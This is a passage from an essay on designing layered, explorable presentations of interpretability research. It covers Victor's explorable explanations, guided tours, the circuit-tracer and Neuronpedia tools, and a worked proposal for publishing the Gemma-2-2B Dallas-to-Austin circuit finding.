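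Victor's 2011 essay on explorable explanations fits quite well with his 2006 objection to making people interact before they could learn anything, although the two seem to conflict. The 2011 examples give the author's answer in the text, and readers interact only if they have a further question. Victor expected hurried readers to skim the Proposition 21 paragraph and casual readers to read it as written. Curious readers could adjust the author's scenario, and the most engaged could invent their own.

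Three months later, in *How Many Households*, Victor (2011) applied both ideas to a New York Times graphic about American households. The original showed one number at a time, so readers had to go through menus to find each one and couldn't see two side by side. Victor's version opens with a bar chart of the main types of household. Clicking a bar filters the data, and further charts let readers narrow the selection by income or ethnicity. Readers learn something before they click anything, and because the bars are also the controls, they can see which ones might be worth clicking. Victor advised designing a graphic that is informative when static, and only then adding interaction.

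Matuschak accepts that some data are too large to understand without interaction, however well a designer presents them. A graph with hundreds of nodes is surely an example.

### Leading readers from the figure into the graph

The household graphic uses drill-down, in which readers start with a complete picture and open parts of it for more detail. Simplified circuit diagrams do the same by showing a box's features when readers hover over it. Drill-down helps readers check specific doubts, such as whether the "Texas" features respond to Texas, but it is poor at revealing omissions because readers can't click on something that isn't there. Authors could partly fix this by adding a grey box labelled "other features" that gives the number of features they left out.

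Segel and Heer noticed that the guided part of a martini glass structure can also teach readers how to use the controls. In the New York Times budget slideshow, the chart stays in the same place on every slide. A slider for choosing years appears about halfway through and moves along with the presentation, so readers have already seen what it does when the text of the fifth slide invites them to drag it.

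The Dallas example doesn't prepare readers this way, because they learn to read a diagram with six boxes and then open a viewer that looks nothing like it. A closer imitation of the slideshow would show the real graph from the start, with most of it greyed out. The Texas features would light up when the text mentioned them, and readers would get the controls at the end. Introductory stories did not make people explore more in the experiments by Boy, Détienne and Fekete, so a tour probably wouldn't attract many more explorers, but it could make exploring easier for the people who try.

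Readers can move through a tour by scrolling or by clicking from step to step. McKenna and colleagues compared the two using *A Visual Introduction to Machine Learning*, a web article whose graphics change as the reader scrolls. They made three more versions of the article, one with only text, one with still pictures, and one as a slideshow with buttons. They split the article into two chapters, and each of their 240 participants read one chapter in one version and the other chapter in another, then rated both versions on 14 questions about engagement, such as whether the experience appealed to their visual senses.

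Adding graphics raised engagement a little, and animating them raised it a little further. The slideshow's slight lead over scrolling could be due to chance. Participants got about four of five comprehension questions right, with no major differences between the groups. This is a weak test of comprehension, because everyone had read two versions before answering.

The study used only one article, and the slideshow differed from the scrolling version in its layout and progress bar as well as its controls. For a circuit tour, the most useful result is that animation helped a little. An author could animate a group of features fading out as researchers suppress it, instead of printing two diagrams side by side.

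McKenna and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had read the article on a tablet, and eight preferred scrolling. But everyone scrolled back and forth to line up the text with the graphics or replay an animation, and three said it was hard to find the perfect view. Steps may therefore be better for a graph, because readers need to stop and look at an exact arrangement of nodes. The author can also link to a particular step.

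### Tools that let readers run the experiment

Readers who want to go beyond the published Claude graphs can use the *circuit-tracer* library. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of its fellowship programme, who worked with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe how the library works. The user chooses a model and a matching replacement model, then types in a prompt. The library traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens back to the prompt, then prunes the resulting graph and displays it. To intervene, the user specifies a feature, the token where it should change and its new value. The library can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-2B is small enough to run for free in Google Colab.

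Neuronpedia offers much of this to people who don't program. Its creator reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) that a graph takes a few seconds to generate and that users had made almost 5,000 in about two weeks. Users can group nodes and share the result by copying the page's address. Researchers who use a different method can upload their own graphs and view them in the same interface.

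The site added interventions in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrated them on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Texas" when the "capital" group was suppressed, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when the "Texas" group was suppressed. Lin then added a California feature that wasn't in the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". He considered the results strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

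With these tools, a viewer comes much closer to what Victor meant by an explorable explanation. In the 2016 journal entry, he suggested two questions about any model that readers can play with. Can a reader learn something from it that the author doesn't know? Could a reader use it to argue against the author?

A reader of the published Claude graphs might notice a feature that the authors overlooked, but a reader who thinks the Texas features are irrelevant can't suppress them to check. On Neuronpedia, the reader can suppress similar features in an open model, or try a different city and see whether the same explanation works.

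Readers who use the library can also test how the choice of replacement model affects the results. For Gemma-2-2B, the library offers some replacement models whose features contribute to every later layer and others whose features contribute to only one layer. A reader worried about hidden intermediate steps could trace the Dallas prompt with both kinds and compare the graphs. Victor wanted readers to be able to edit an author's assumptions, and the choice of replacement model is one of the biggest assumptions in circuit tracing.

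Readers can use these controls without thinking critically. Victor considered readers passive if they simply accepted what an author taught them, "no matter how much 'interacting' they're doing". Someone who repeats Lin's California demonstration and gets Sacramento has learned to use the page but hasn't yet tested the explanation on anything new.

### Why the tools needed videos

A newcomer to a graph page has many things to click on but little indication of where to start. Experienced researchers know which nodes are probably boring, when to recheck a label and when to give up on a path. These judgements are hard to write down as instructions, but people can learn some of them by watching a researcher work.

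This is probably why so much video accompanied the tools. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast episode with Emmanuel Ameisen, lasts almost two hours. The hosts held it back for weeks until the open tools were available. When Lin announced the graph pages, he recommended the video version because it demonstrated them. By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire had also made a two-part series, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, on how to generate and analyse a graph.

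A video is entirely author-driven, so it can serve as the guided part of a martini glass. For a single finding, authors could record five minutes instead of two hours, showing themselves opening the graph, checking one label and one connection, and running one intervention. Including a moment when they change their minds about a label would help, because a polished tour could make the groups seem obvious.

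### The tools in late 2026

In August 2025, the graph pages accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens, but those over 16 tokens were cramped enough to need a special wide view. Researchers have since extended the tools to more models and more of the computation. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that *circuit-tracer* could work with any model in the widely used Transformers software library once someone had written a simple mapping for that model. Neuronpedia could then make graphs for Google's Gemma 3 models.

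The site added graphs that include attention in April 2026. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) remarked at the time that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt to an AI model. They thought these tools had become hard to find, and started a public directory of them. One project they featured helps AI agents rerun an interpretability paper's experiments on other models.

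Neuronpedia's graphs and interventions also now run on faster software, which Lin (2026) released in *Introducing: interp-engine*. In one comparison on a large open model, the new software was about seven times as fast as the standard Transformers library. Lin wrote that the gain would let the site host larger models and accept longer prompts.

Some of the newest viewers are easier to read than a graph. The Jacobian lens is the method behind Gurnee and colleagues' lists of words that a model is disposed to say. Neuronpedia's introduction to the lens uses the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Like the Dallas prompt, this question takes two steps to answer, and the lens is meant to reveal the hidden step. Readers see words, so they don't have to interpret features first. But *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens is good for finding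 what a model represents and reveals little about how the model computes it, so a paper that claims to have found a circuit still needs to show the connections.

### A two-step circuit in three layers

A team could publish the Dallas finding for Gemma-2-2B, a model anyone can run, in three layers: a figure with an intervention result, a viewer, and the full graph with its code. Hanna and colleagues have published most of this material, but not in this form.

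The figure has to work without the other layers, because most readers will probably never open them. It would have boxes for Dallas, Texas, "capital" and the answer, and arrows for both the route through Texas and the direct one. Next to the diagram, it would show what happened when the researchers replaced Texas with California. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. These were the model's most likely next tokens:

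| Before the intervention | After the intervention |
|---|---|
| Austin (44%) | Sacramento (30%) |
| not (8%) | San (11%) |
| the (5%) | Austin (9%) |
| Texas (4%) | not (8%) |
| Fort (4%) | the (4%) |

The percentages belong in the figure because readers who saw only "Austin becomes Sacramento" would assume the swap had worked as cleanly as it did in Claude, where Sacramento reached 97%. For readers who go no further, a caption could give the claim, the best evidence for it and a rough idea of how much is missing: "Gemma-2-2B seems to answer partly by way of Texas. Replacing its Texas features with California features makes Sacramento the most likely answer. The diagram leaves out most of the graph's features, and the method can't explain all the computation."

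Clicking a box in the figure would open the viewer in the state the figure shows, with the same groups and names and that box selected. The viewer can already do most of this because it stores the whole arrangement in its URL. The URL that Hanna and colleagues give for their Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6 and pins 26 nodes. Nineteen of these are in five named groups, including six features in "Texas" and two in "preposition followed by place name". The URL is about a thousand characters long, so a printed paper would need a short link.

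Some people will open the viewer from a shared link and never see the article. They need a line at the top that gives the prompt, the claim and one thing to check, with a link back to the figure. A button that restores the published view would address Victor's worry about getting lost. The viewer should also have the California swap ready to run, so readers can reproduce the figure's result before changing anything.

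In the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues put feature 5943 of layer 21 in a group about naming capital cities. Lin uses the same feature to illustrate automatic labelling. An older method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer one described it just as "cities". A reader can look at the passages and decide whether "capital" is justified. Feature 15589 of layer 20 appears twice among the pinned nodes. At the word "Dallas" it belongs to the "Texas" group, but at the final word, "is", it belongs to no group. A reader might wonder whether suppressing it in both places would have a larger effect.

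The third layer contains the unpruned graph and a notebook that computes it. People who start here, or have an AI agent do so, need the exact prompt, the versions of the model and replacement model, the features in each group, and the strength of each intervention. For the California swap, they also need to know that the researchers intervened only in model layers 16 to 21. The notebook should list the expected probabilities so that users can tell whether their copy works.

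All three layers have to describe the same experiment, but they can easily become inconsistent. Hanna and colleagues' text gives the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but their probability chart is titled with "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They also report using a replacement model with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 for each of Gemma's 26 layers. Yet all of the features pinned in their link have numbers below 16,000, so the linked graph probably comes from a smaller replacement model. Neither mismatch undermines the main result, but a reader couldn't reliably trace the published percentages to particular features in the viewer. The team could avoid this by having the notebook generate the diagram's groups, the table and the link from one file.

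Readers would move down a layer when they had a question they couldn't answer from the current one. Someone who doubted the "Texas" box could click on it, read its six features, and notice that one of them is also active at the last word. They could then suppress both copies in the viewer and share the result. In the notebook, they could repeat the test with twenty other cities and with the other kind of replacement model. If the result changed the team's account of the circuit, the team would need to correct both the figure and the viewer.
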